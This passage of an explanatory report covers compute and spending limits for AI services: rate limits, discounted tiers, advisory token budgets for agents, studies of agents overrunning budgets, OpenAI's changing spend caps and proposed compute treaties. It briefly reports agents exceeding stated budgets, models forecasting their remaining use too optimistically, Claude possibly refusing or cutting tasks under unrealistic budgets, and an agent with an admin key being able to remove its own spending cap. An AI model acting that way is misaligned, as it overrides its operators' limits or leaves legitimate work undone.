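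Microsoft's *Priority processing* sets the same growth limit of 50% in 15 minutes. Mistral's *Priority Tier* lets customers choose to have requests use Priority when it is available and Standard when it isn't. Anthropic has moved away from selling priority this way. Its *Service tiers* calls the tiers "legacy" and limits Priority to organisations that already have a capacity commitment.

Google's *Flex inference* explains that Flex requests run on off-peak capacity and that Google may drop them when standard traffic rises. Google doesn't move them up to Standard, because that would double the price without the customer's agreement. However, its sample code tries Flex three times and then sends the request at the standard price. A customer who copies this code and budgets for the half price will run out of money sooner when Google is busy. OpenAI also offers flexible processing at batch prices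 and doesn't charge for requests it turns away for lack of capacity.

OpenAI's *Batch API* offers half-price processing within 24 hours, with separate and much higher rate limits. OpenAI cancels any work it can't finish in that time, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. Batches suit thousands of independent questions, but not an agent that needs one answer before it can ask the next. An agent that takes 30 such steps could need 30 days if each batch took the full 24 hours. At Google's target times for Flex, the same steps would take between 30 minutes and seven and a half hours.

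These discounts lower the bill without reducing compute. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $40 per million output tokens in Fast mode, which implies $20 at the standard rate and $10 with a 50% batch discount. If the team's extra 400 units are 400,000 output tokens, they cost $16 in Fast mode, $8 at the standard rate or $4 in batch. A company that stays within a dollar budget by moving its work from the standard rate to batch can generate twice as many tokens for the same money.

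### Smaller models, weekly limits and paid overage

ChatGPT's switch from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking, described earlier, limits use of the more expensive model, but the compute it saves depends on how many attempts users need to get a satisfactory answer. Suppose each answer takes 10 units of compute on a large model and 2 on a smaller one. Forty more answers would use 80 units on the smaller model instead of 400 on the large one. If the smaller model takes five attempts to produce each satisfactory answer, the saving disappears. Switching models lets someone with an urgent request get an answer immediately, though a worse answer may not help them.

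Anthropic's subscriptions combine a five-hour limit with a weekly one, which solves the token bucket's problem with total use. Suppose the limits were 100 units per five hours and 1,000 per week. A week contains about 33 five-hour periods, so the shorter limit alone would allow about 3,300 units, while the weekly limit allows only ten full periods. A heavy user could reach the weekly limit just over two days into the week and then have no usage left for almost five days. A user who reaches only the five-hour limit waits at most five hours.

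Paid overage, such as Anthropic's usage credits, removes that wait, so it disrupts urgent work the least. Without a spending cap, however, total use depends on how much the customer is willing to pay. Proposals to charge AI developers for excess compute have the same problem.

### Soft limits backed by a hard limit

Many accounts have soft limits per minute and hard limits per month. Anthropic's token buckets delay work briefly, while its monthly spending caps stop it at $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Customers with custom arrangements have no monthly cap.

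A program normally receives error 429 both when it exceeds a rate limit and when the customer has reached the monthly cap. After a rate-limit error, it can usually try again within a short time. Once the customer reaches the monthly cap, every attempt fails until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the limit. A program that treats the two errors alike will keep retrying for days or weeks, so it has to check the more detailed error code that comes with the refusal.

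The hard limit can also rise as the customer spends more. OpenAI allows $5,000 of use a month to a customer who has paid $250 in total, and $200,000 a month to one who has paid $1,000. It raises the limit automatically. This protects OpenAI against a new account that suddenly runs up a huge bill, but does little to restrain established customers, who have to set their own lower limits.

Fair-share can weaken a hard limit on a cluster. Slurm can enforce a limit on recorded use, but if the record of old use decays, the total may never reach the limit. For example, if recorded use has a half-life of 14 days, the total for a team that steadily uses 100 GPU-hours a day levels off at 100 × 14 ÷ ln 2, or about 2,020 GPU-hours. A limit of 2,500 GPU-hours would never stop this team, although it uses 36,500 GPU-hours a year.

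SchedMD notes that hard limits have less effect when recorded use fades over time. An operator can make the limits firm by turning off the fading and resetting the count each month, but SchedMD generally advises against this because everyone might run out of time and leave the cluster idle. The Technical University of Denmark's guide, *Slurm job scheduler*, gives an example configuration that keeps a half-life of seven days and enforces limits alongside fair-share. The Swedish centre has a simpler compromise, a second limit that stops projects at 1.5 times their allocation.

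### Comparing the designs

| Design | Total use permitted | Predictability | Harm to urgent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | b + rt, usually a very high total | High, since the rate is fixed | Usually a short delay; worse for sudden bursts |
| Fair-share or low priority | Whatever capacity others leave | Low, since it depends on others' demand | None on an idle machine, possibly days on a busy one |
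| Grace period | Up to the hard limit, if there is one | High, since the user knows the deadline | None at first, then refusal |
| Throttle with a hard limit | Up to the hard limit | Fairly high | Slow work, then lost work |
| Flex or batch | No separate cap, and more tokens per dollar | Low for Flex; a 24-hour deadline for batch | Severe |
| Smaller model | Full quota on the large model, plus use of the smaller one | High for speed, lower for quality | Little delay, but possibly worse answers |
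| Five-hour and weekly limits | Up to the weekly limit | High | A wait of hours or days |
| Paid overage | As much as the customer will pay for | Known price per token, unknown bill | None while the money lasts |

Only the designs with a firm second limit guarantee that total use stays low, but they can all block urgent work once someone reaches that limit. An operator can make this less likely by stopping ordinary jobs from using the full allowance. Anthropic lets customers do this by setting rate limits for separate workspaces. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The team with a hard limit of 1,200 units could likewise stop its demoted jobs at 1,100 and keep the last 100 for urgent work.

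## What an AI agent does when it is told its budget

An operator can also instruct the agent to stay within a budget and rely on the agent to stop in time. This can avoid the half-finished work that hard caps cause, because the agent can finish something smaller when its budget is running out, but only if it follows the instruction.

### A sentence, a countdown or training

The simplest way to tell an agent its budget is to state it in the prompt. This soon becomes less useful, because the agent has no reliable count of the tokens it has used since. A countdown solves this by adding the remaining budget to the conversation as the agent works. A developer can also train a model to keep to stated budgets, usually by rewarding it less when it goes over.

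Anthropic offers a token countdown for most of its recent Claude models. *Task budgets* describes it as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The customer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything Claude does in response to one message, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's servers then show Claude a running count of the tokens left. Claude may occasionally exceed the budget when stopping partway through a step would be more disruptive than finishing it.

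Only max_tokens is enforced, and it caps each request, not the whole task. Anthropic's sample code sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens of 128,000. With these settings, a single request could use twice the task budget before reaching the cap, and a task of 50 requests could produce 6.4 million output tokens.

The countdown also differs from the bill. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude checks some software for security problems in three requests, and the countdown falls from 100,000 tokens to about 81,000. The countdown includes each piece of text only once, but the customer's program resends the whole conversation with every request, so it sends about 20,800 tokens of input and receives 15,000 of output. Stored input is cheaper, but a customer who needs a dollar limit has to calculate it separately.

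### The placebo experiment

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* separates the effect of a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. The experiment covers 5,835 runs with two open models, mostly Qwen3-Coder-30B. In each run, the agent received a short faulty program and returned a complete corrected version. It then learned how many hidden tests that version passed and could try again, up to a total of ten attempts.

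The main part used 136 tasks and a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The researchers ran every task four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. Where they enforced the cap, their software reserved tokens for each call and refused any call that might not fit.

The budget sentence gave the agent its total budget and said that both input and output counted toward it. Because any extra sentence might change a model's behaviour, the researchers also tested a placebo sentence of similar length, which said only that the task was one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

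| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Tasks solved | Mean tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

When the researchers stated the budget but didn't enforce it, mean token use fell by only 8% and was still six times the budget. Even this drop may not have come from the agent trying to use fewer tokens. All the runs without an enforced cap had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which 136 runs reached when the budget wasn't stated and 121 reached when it was. Runs that reach the ceiling use so many tokens that having 15 fewer of them could account for the whole drop.

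Enforcing the cap had a much larger effect. It cut the tokens used per solved task by a factor of about twelve, but the agent solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks. Without the cap, the agent would use about 47,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved, so the cap is worthwhile only if a repaired program is worth less to the operator than those tokens.

Announcing the enforced cap raised success by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but a placebo, an irrelevant sentence, raised it by 7.2 points. The announcement therefore did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. With a tighter cap of about one attempt, it did 4.2 points worse, and that interval just excluded zero.

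Agents that received a countdown after each turn did no better, solving 58.0% of tasks against 58.7% for agents that received a neutral line instead. Telling the agent to plan its work or warning it that the attempt would end at the limit didn't help either. These extra tests had only 138 runs each, so they could have missed small effects. It is also unclear why the placebo helped. The researchers tried only one placebo sentence, and its mention of an evaluation may have affected the agent.

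Tighter caps reduce the agent's success rate more. On a separate set of 18 tasks, the agent solved 63.0% with a cap that allowed about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. The second model, the much smaller Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none in 108 capped runs.

These results come from small repairs by open models that the researchers had compressed to run on ordinary processors. Even the uncapped comparison group had a 40,000-token ceiling, which stopped a quarter of its runs, so the full loss from the cap may be more than 20 points. The tasks also gave the agent few ways to save tokens, because it had to return a whole program each time and the budget allowed only about two tries. An agent working on a large codebase can decide which files to read and which tests to run, so knowing its budget might help it more. The researchers had planned to test a commercial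 frontier model on such work but lacked the funding.

### Newer models on longer tasks

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on jobs with much more room for planning. Each agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by judging how well products matched shoppers' searches. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens. That was far too few tokens to read every item, so it needed to write a program or train a small model to do the work. Each agent was told that the run would end at either limit, and it could check its remaining time and tokens at any time.

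Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token cap. The agent had already saved its answers in 13 of these, but it hadn't delivered the required file in the other eight, four of which were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one run, OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget. The agent then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking the budget between steps does little to prevent this, because a script can use most of the budget within one step.

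Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 interrupted runs with the budget stated but not enforced. Some results improved greatly. On a test of recognising AI-written text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had gone badly enough to be cut off.

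Most of the weak results had other causes. With the repeated runs included, 47 of the 60 still fell clearly short of what the same model achieved when it judged items one at a time, down from 48. For example, one Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent misread a shortened display of its input file, returned 49 answers out of millions and stopped with almost all of its budget unused.

Every agent in this experiment knew its budget, so there is no way to tell whether the information helped. The experiment does show that telling frontier models their budget and giving them a way to check it isn't enough to keep them within it.

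### Forecasting the rest of the task

An agent that knows how many tokens it has left still has to judge how many the task will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, software repairs, questions that needed several searches, and a simulated warehouse business, where the budget covered money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

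The researchers first recorded each model working without a budget. They then replayed the run up to each turn, added a summary of what the model had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run had already happened, the researchers could compare each forecast with the actual figure.

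For runs that succeeded, the score rewarded ranges that were both correct and narrow:

score = 1 − (width of the range ÷ actual remaining use)

A forecast range scored zero if it missed the number of tokens the run went on to use, or if it was wider than that number. If a run used 1,000 more tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7 and a forecast of 800 to 950 would score zero. A model also scored zero if it declared a successful run impossible.

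In all 20 combinations of model and task, the forecasts of remaining use were too low more often than too high. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the warehouse task, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the actual figure. Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at forecasting their remaining use on it. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the actual figure less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

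The models also kept predicting success late into runs that eventually failed. After 60% of the budget was gone, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and that rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent that predicts it will finish has little reason to change its plan when a countdown gets low, which may help explain why telling agents their budget has so little effect.

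An operator can still use the forecasts to decide when to stop a run. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending a run the first time the model declared the task impossible. This would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used in failed runs, and reduced overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule can save many tokens even though the models are generally optimistic, because a single "impossible" ends the run, and some models gave that answer early even if they later changed their minds.

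The total bill falls by less than these percentages. If failed runs account for 30% of an operator's tokens, the rule saves only about 8% to 19% of all tokens, before counting the cost of the forecasts. On the search questions the rule saved almost nothing, because runs usually ended before the model predicted failure.

### Training models to stay within a budget

In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to keep their reasoning on mathematics problems within a stated length. Their software inserted a marker each time a model used another eighth of its budget. In the last phase of training, they rewarded the models for correct answers and for using most of the budget, and penalized going over much more heavily than stopping short.

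When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had been trained only with limits of 6,000 tokens, it finished within a limit of 2,000 on 47.0% of problems. After training with progressively tighter limits and then a mixture of limits, that share rose to 79.8%, and accuracy at the 2,000-token limit rose from 79.6% to 81.6%. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the final version finished in time on 95.4% of problems.

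Even after training, a fifth of the answers ran over at the tightest limit, and Wen and colleagues also kept a hard cap. When the model reached the limit, their software cut off its reasoning and gave it 50 more tokens to state an answer. This can get something useful from an interrupted run with few extra tokens, at least when the answer is short.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to manage a budget over many steps, using Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the agents wrote code to operate simulated apps. At every turn they received their total and remaining budget, measured in tokens, steps or calls to the apps.

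Before training, the agents often failed to finish in time even when told their budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks in time and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only success improved the results, but the agents still tended to go over budget. Methods that also withheld the reward or imposed a penalty for going over worked better, increasing both the number of tasks completed in time and the share of runs that stayed within budget.

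These agents also learned to make more calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step when limited to ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when limited to 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. So a stated budget can change an agent's behaviour, but in these experiments the agent first had to learn from the consequences of going over budget.

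One method gave zero reward to any run that went over budget, while another gave −1, a lower reward than for failing within budget. The negative reward generally produced the best compliance, though no method produced perfect compliance. However, agents trained with it were on average 6.0 percentage points behind the best method in tasks completed within budget, compared with 3.3 points for the zero reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make an agent hesitant near its limit.

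The training carried over to budgets the agents hadn't practised with and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. However, Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of budget. A company that rents a commercial model usually has to rely on whatever training the provider has done.

### When an advisory budget needs a cap behind it

An advisory budget is useful when the model has learned to follow one, a modest overshoot is acceptable, and a shorter answer is better than an interrupted one. For example, a research assistant can stop searching and write up what it has found.

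The stated budget needs to be realistic. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that if a budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for coding work that would take hours, Claude may refuse the task, reduce it drastically or stop early with a partial result. The company recommends first measuring usage without a budget, then starting with a budget near the 99th percentile, which only one task in a hundred exceeds. A budget at that level will rarely shorten ordinary tasks, but it can still discourage unusually long ones.

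An operator needs an enforced cap if overshooting the budget would be unaffordable or dangerous. An operator also needs one for an agent that runs unattended, starts other agents or launches scripts that make their own paid calls, because much of the spending can happen before the agent next checks its budget.

A spending cap can pause an agent without destroying its unfinished work. Avilla (2026) demonstrates this in *Budgets* with Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which keeps a paused agent's files and conversation. An agent researching a software market had a cap of 10 cents, but it stopped at 12 cents because Anthropic checks the cap between requests. By then it had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

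A pause works only if a person or another program decides whether to continue. That decision shouldn't be based on the agent's own estimate of how much more it needs, because such estimates tend to be too low.

It would make sense to combine the two controls by setting the advisory budget somewhat below the cap, so that the agent has room to finish. Anthropic's customers can't yet do this with its built-in features alone, because task budgets don't work on Managed Agents. They have to use task budgets through the ordinary interface and add a cap on the whole task in their own software. An operator might set a budget of 80,000 tokens under a cap of 100,000, leaving 20,000 for a last tool call and a final report. The operator can also tell the agent to save a usable draft early, in case it reaches the cap before finishing.

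## Account budgets that warn but do not stop spending

If an operator's own software fails to stop an agent, the provider's account limit is the next safeguard, but it works only if it blocks requests. For part of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's "budget" setting apparently only sent emails, and some customers didn't learn this until they had overspent.

### How OpenAI's budgets changed

OpenAI offered a hard spending limit on accounts by early 2023, but customers complained that it didn't always work. In the forum thread *API charged $300+ above spending hard limit*, a customer claimed to have spent $489 despite a $110 limit. In a March reply, JustinC (2023) wrote that OpenAI's budgeting seemed to have many problems.

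In May 2024, OpenAI let customers give each project its own access keys and monthly spending limit. In his blog post *OpenAI*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the text beside the new setting: once a project's usage exceeded the limit, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". Willison was pleased that he could now publish an experimental demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

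OpenAI later changed the text to mean the opposite. In the thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, early commenters tell a developer to set a dollar limit, but later ones report that the button is gone. One quotes OpenAI's new description, under which requests over the budget "will continue to be processed without interruption" and the customer only gets alerts.

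The change probably happened around the middle of 2025, but this date is based on users' recollections. In October 2025, ea016 wrote in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that it had happened "a few months ago". A user writing in spring 2026 said it had happened about a year earlier. The limit for whole organisations seems to have changed before the limit for projects. Customers in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* complained that OpenAI hadn't told them about the change.

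In *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer describes setting a $1 budget on a test project, exceeding it and continuing to make calls after the warning email arrived. The customer claims that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits were now only notifications and that the documentation was wrong. A similar complaint, *Pricing page*, quotes a promise still on OpenAI's website that it would "stop serving your requests" once the monthly budget was reached.

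User reports from 2026 conflict on whether spending caps stop requests. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread from no later than early May, an account owner claims that a project had spent $1,800 under a $1,000 cap. Another user replies that no hard cap had worked for about a year. The owner counters that caps had cut off several projects five days earlier, usually a few dollars or a few minutes late. A third customer also remembers requests failing a little above the limit.

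These reports could all be honest. OpenAI may have removed the caps from different accounts at different times, or old caps may have kept working after customers lost the ability to edit them. Some of the projects might have reached a different limit. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these explanations, so it's unclear which customers had a working cap in early 2026.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new ways to manage spend alerts on 26 May 2026 and hard spend limits for organisations and projects on 22 July. Customers therefore have a documented hard cap again, a little over two years after Willison's post.

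### What OpenAI's controls do now

According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a monthly spend limit only monitors spending unless someone has selected "Enforce a hard limit", which makes requests fail once the limit is reached. Several other limits apply separately. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists a different error code for each and warns that retrying won't restore access.

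| Control | Does it stop use? | How spending can exceed it | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend alert | No | Requests simply continue | Not applicable |
| Project hard limit | Yes, if turned on | A small amount before the block takes effect | Project and organisation owners |
| Organisation hard limit | Yes, if turned on | The same | Organisation owners |
| Usage limit assigned by OpenAI | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI |
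| Prepaid balance | Yes, after a delay | The balance can become negative | Anyone who may buy credits, or automatic reload |
| ChatGPT workspace: limit per user | Yes | A running task may finish | Workspace owners and admins, and some group managers |
| ChatGPT workspace: overage limit | Yes, if set | Running requests may finish | Workspace owners and admins |

OpenAI says spending can exceed a hard limit by a small amount but doesn't promise a maximum, so customers can't work out how far below their actual budget to set the limit. In the thread *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached*, Bitcot_Kaushal claims that requests sent through LangSmith, a tool for monitoring AI programs, continued past a hard limit until the account balance was negative. Requests from another program failed as they should. Nobody in the thread established the cause,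 but delayed enforcement could explain the difference if the LangSmith requests came first.

A prepaid balance may not stop spending as soon as the credits run out, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to rely on it as an instant cut-off. Any use before the cut-off takes effect becomes a negative balance, which OpenAI deducts from the next purchase. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a user claims that this delay led to a debt more than a hundred times the original deposit. The complaint is unverified, and the debt is much larger than the few dollars that other users report.

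OpenAI also turns on automatic reload by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. The customer can set a monthly limit on reloads, but this doesn't limit total spending. For example, someone with $100 in credits and a reload limit of $50 can spend $150 that month, plus the cost of any usage that goes through after the balance reaches zero.

For ChatGPT company and university workspaces on contracts billed in credits, OpenAI sets no overage limit by default, so use can continue after the organisation has spent its shared credits. Setting the limit to zero blocks new requests at that point, but requests already running may finish and leave a small debt. Administrators can also raise a user's limit until the end of the month or billing period.

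The person spending the money can sometimes raise the cap. A project owner can change the project's hard limit, though the organisation's limit still applies. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents commands that let software update or delete the organisation's limit, so an agent that obtained an administrator's key with permission to use them could remove that limit on its own spending.

### Limits at other providers

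When an ordinary Anthropic developer account reaches the monthly cap described earlier, Anthropic refuses further requests until the next month unless it raises the limit. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can set their own spend limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*, members can ask for an increase, and an administrator's program can process the queue of these requests. The program needs a key with permission to change spend limits, and only the company's Primary Owner can create one.

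Anthropic's caps can also take effect slightly late, as with Avilla's agent, but that agent's two-cent overshoot wouldn't matter on a $100 cap.

Cloudflare sells a gateway that passes a customer's requests to several AI providers. In June 2026 it added limits that block requests once spending exceeds the budget (Cloudflare, *Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). A company can set several limits at once, such as $200 a day for each user and $10,000 a day for everyone combined. The limits work only for models whose prices Cloudflare knows, so a company that adds an unusual model may need a separate control for it. Amazon's Bedrock service also has a cap, according to Khan. It can revoke access when a session exceeds its budget, but it can't divide that budget among the session's agents.

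Customers disagree about whether Google's budgets stop spending. One developer in the thread about missing buttons claims that Google has working budget limits for AI. Another, in the thread about the $1 test, claims to have checked several other major providers and found that they handled budgets the same way OpenAI did at the time. Neither names a product or describes any testing, so a Google customer would do better to repeat the $1 test than to trust either claim.

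### Khan's catalogue of overspending

The forum complaints show that some customers overspent, but the complaints are scattered and hard to verify. Khan's more systematic collection, drawn from bug reports on GitHub, contains 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and April 2026 from 21 open-source projects for building or running AI agents.

Khan selected agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Each project also had to offer a budget or cost setting, or have an issue whose title reported overspending. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and used a language model to filter the results of the first batch. Khan kept an issue in the catalogue if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, if it described how the failure happened, or if a maintainer admitted the general problem in it.

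This left 110 entries. Besides the 63 incidents, Khan counts 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. The mechanisms cover all 110 entries, so they don't give the causes of the 63 incidents alone:

| Main mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats a failing step (retry loop) | 27 |
| The developer can't see the true cost | 22 |
| The conversation or prompt keeps growing | 13 |
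| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no working budget control | 12 |
| An agent delegates work to many others | 11 |
| The software silently drops a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media multiply the cost | 6 |

One user reported the largest documented loss, about $2,150, which accounts for most of the money lost in the catalogue's cases. Another user spent $235 in four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one project, a component meant to observe the agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

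Users who can't see their costs clearly can run up a large bill in a few requests. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, an OpenAI customer claims to have been charged $82 for seven requests, although the dashboard showed only 18,000 tokens. The customer blamed several million hidden reasoning tokens. A reply gives the price of GPT-5.2 pro as $168 per million output tokens. At that price, $82 would buy about 490,000 tokens, or 70,000 per request, which is fewer than the customer supposed but still far more than the dashboard showed.

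Maintainers often fixed the reported bugs within a day or two. Khan observes that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for them. This is not very surprising, since a catalogue of reported overruns would be unlikely to include any that someone had prevented.

The catalogue can show that overspending recurs but not how often it happens, because Khan chose projects partly on the basis that people had reported overspending in them. Estimating a rate would also require the number of agent runs that stayed within budget, which developers have no reason to report. The count rose from 18 entries in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then.

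Khan also searched 20 popular agent projects that were not chosen for their budget problems, and 12 had at least one possible case. This makes it less likely that the original 21 were unusual, but Khan was the only person to code these cases and had the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 found. The result is still a share of projects, so a project with a million users counts even if only one of them was affected.

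To test the coding of the main catalogue, a second person labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed closely on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 means no more agreement than chance would predict, and 1 means complete agreement). These labels don't match the division into 63 incidents and 47 other entries, so the score supports the count of 63 only indirectly.

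The two coders agreed only moderately on the eight mechanisms (0.44). They agreed fairly well on poor cost visibility (0.78) and media costs (0.65), but the other categories overlap. If an agent delegates a failing task to ten others and each keeps retrying it, the case could reasonably count as a retry loop or a delegation problem. The count of 27 retry loops is therefore rough, and Khan calls the division into mechanisms exploratory.

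A hard cap on the account would limit the loss from all eight mechanisms, because the provider bills for calls regardless of what caused them. The amount saved depends on how often the cap resets. The Claude Code user was spending about $59 a day, so a monthly cap of $200 would have taken more than three days to stop the spending and saved only $35. A daily cap of $20 would have kept the four-day total to about $80.

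### Alerts or cut-offs

The main argument for alerts is that a hard cap can turn a billing problem into an outage. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic, the requests from a business's customers. A company may reach its cap simply because it has suddenly become popular. In *Can't change monthly usage limit, "must be on a paid plan*, one user worried that an old limit, which still worked but which customers could no longer edit, might shut off an account on the eighth of the month.

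The second argument is that billing data arrive late. In *I’d like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well*, a user guesses that OpenAI had no hard cap because many requests would get through before the charges were recorded. OpenAI acknowledges such a delay. A delay makes some overshoot likely, but an operator can bound it as shown earlier, and a cap that stops spending at $110 instead of $100 is still much better than one that never stops it. OpenAI also enforced its own monthly limits on accounts throughout this period, and has since restored the customer's hard cap despite the delay.

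People who want a cut-off worry most about leaked keys and runaway loops. Anyone with a leaked key can spend the owner's money, and ea016 pointed out that the highest tier allowed $200,000 a month. An alert helps only once somebody reads it and acts. If a loop spends $2 a minute and the alert arrives at 11 p.m., an owner who reads it at 7 a.m. has lost another $960. A user in *How to set organization usage limits?* adds that stopping the abuse could mean deleting every project's keys, which would also break working programs.

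A beginner started that thread after setting a $10 budget, noticing a $100,000 usage limit further down the same page, and wondering which one applied. For somebody experimenting at home, losing access for a few days does little harm, but even a small chance of a $2,000 bill is worth avoiding.

A business can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. A hard cap is worth having if:

chance of runaway spending × money the cap would save > chance of stopping legitimate work × cost of the outage

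Suppose a hobbyist and a shop each have a 2% chance per year of a runaway bill from which a cap would save $2,000. The cap is then worth $40 a year to each of them. If the hobbyist has a 20% chance of a needless outage that costs $5, the expected loss is $1. If the shop has the same chance of an outage but would lose $5,000 in sales, its expected loss is $1,000, and it should prefer an alert or a much higher cap. The higher cap is often the better choice, because a leaked key may well push usage to ten times its normal level, which legitimate use is unlikely to reach.

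Hard caps also let an attacker cause an outage by using a stolen key to spend the whole month's budget on the first day. Separate project caps limit the damage, provided that their total fits within the organisation's limit. Short-lived keys also help by limiting how long a thief can keep spending, though not how fast. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to set a maximum lifetime for new keys, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

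While OpenAI had no hard cap, customers built their own substitutes. The user who ran the $1 test planned a program that would monitor each project's spending and restrict its models at the threshold. Others suggested buying small amounts of credit with automatic reload off, or sending requests through a gateway with its own limits. These methods take work, and the same user couldn't find a gateway that supported all of OpenAI's services. Beginners, who may need the protection most, are the least likely to set up these substitutes.

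### Defaults for experimenters and businesses

A provider could serve both groups by asking customers, when they create a project, whether it will have live users. If it won't, the provider should by default turn the hard cap on, at a low amount the customer confirms, and turn automatic reload off. A customer who then reaches the cap loses an afternoon's experiment but can raise the cap.

A project with live users should start with early alerts and a hard cap well above normal spending. A project that normally spends $1,000 a month might have alerts at $800 and $1,500 and a hard cap at $3,000. OpenAI's default project alert comes at 100% of the limit. If the hard cap is on, that is too late to prevent an outage, because the block follows almost at once.

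The same project also needs a daily cap, perhaps $200. A loop that costs $2 a minute would take 25 hours to use up the $3,000, but would reach the daily cap in 100 minutes. The project spends about $33 on an ordinary day, so its traffic could grow sixfold before the daily cap interrupted it.

The right to raise a cap should belong to someone other than the person or agent it limits, and whoever holds that right has to be reachable when the business is open. Increases could expire at the end of the month by default, as OpenAI already allows in ChatGPT workspaces. If a provider decides to turn hard caps into alerts, it should tell customers beforehand and keep existing caps in force until their owners agree.

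## Fixed caps on the compute of AI developers

Account limits restrict a provider's customers. Governments have also set compute thresholds for the companies that develop AI models, but the thresholds now in law don't limit how much compute a developer may use.

### Thresholds that forbid nothing

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute that developers may exceed if they take on extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

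The American thresholds work the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 federal executive order also required registration above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it, according to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

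### Proposals for a real cap

Caps that would forbid training runs above a fixed size exist only as proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. States would regulate systems between the two thresholds and prohibit anyone from developing, possessing or using a system above the higher one. Companies would have to withdraw existing models that exceed it. The treaty has no procedure for exempting individual projects, but its members would review the threshold at least once a year. A future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and rehearse emergency plans for halting a run. Any state could leave on six months' notice.

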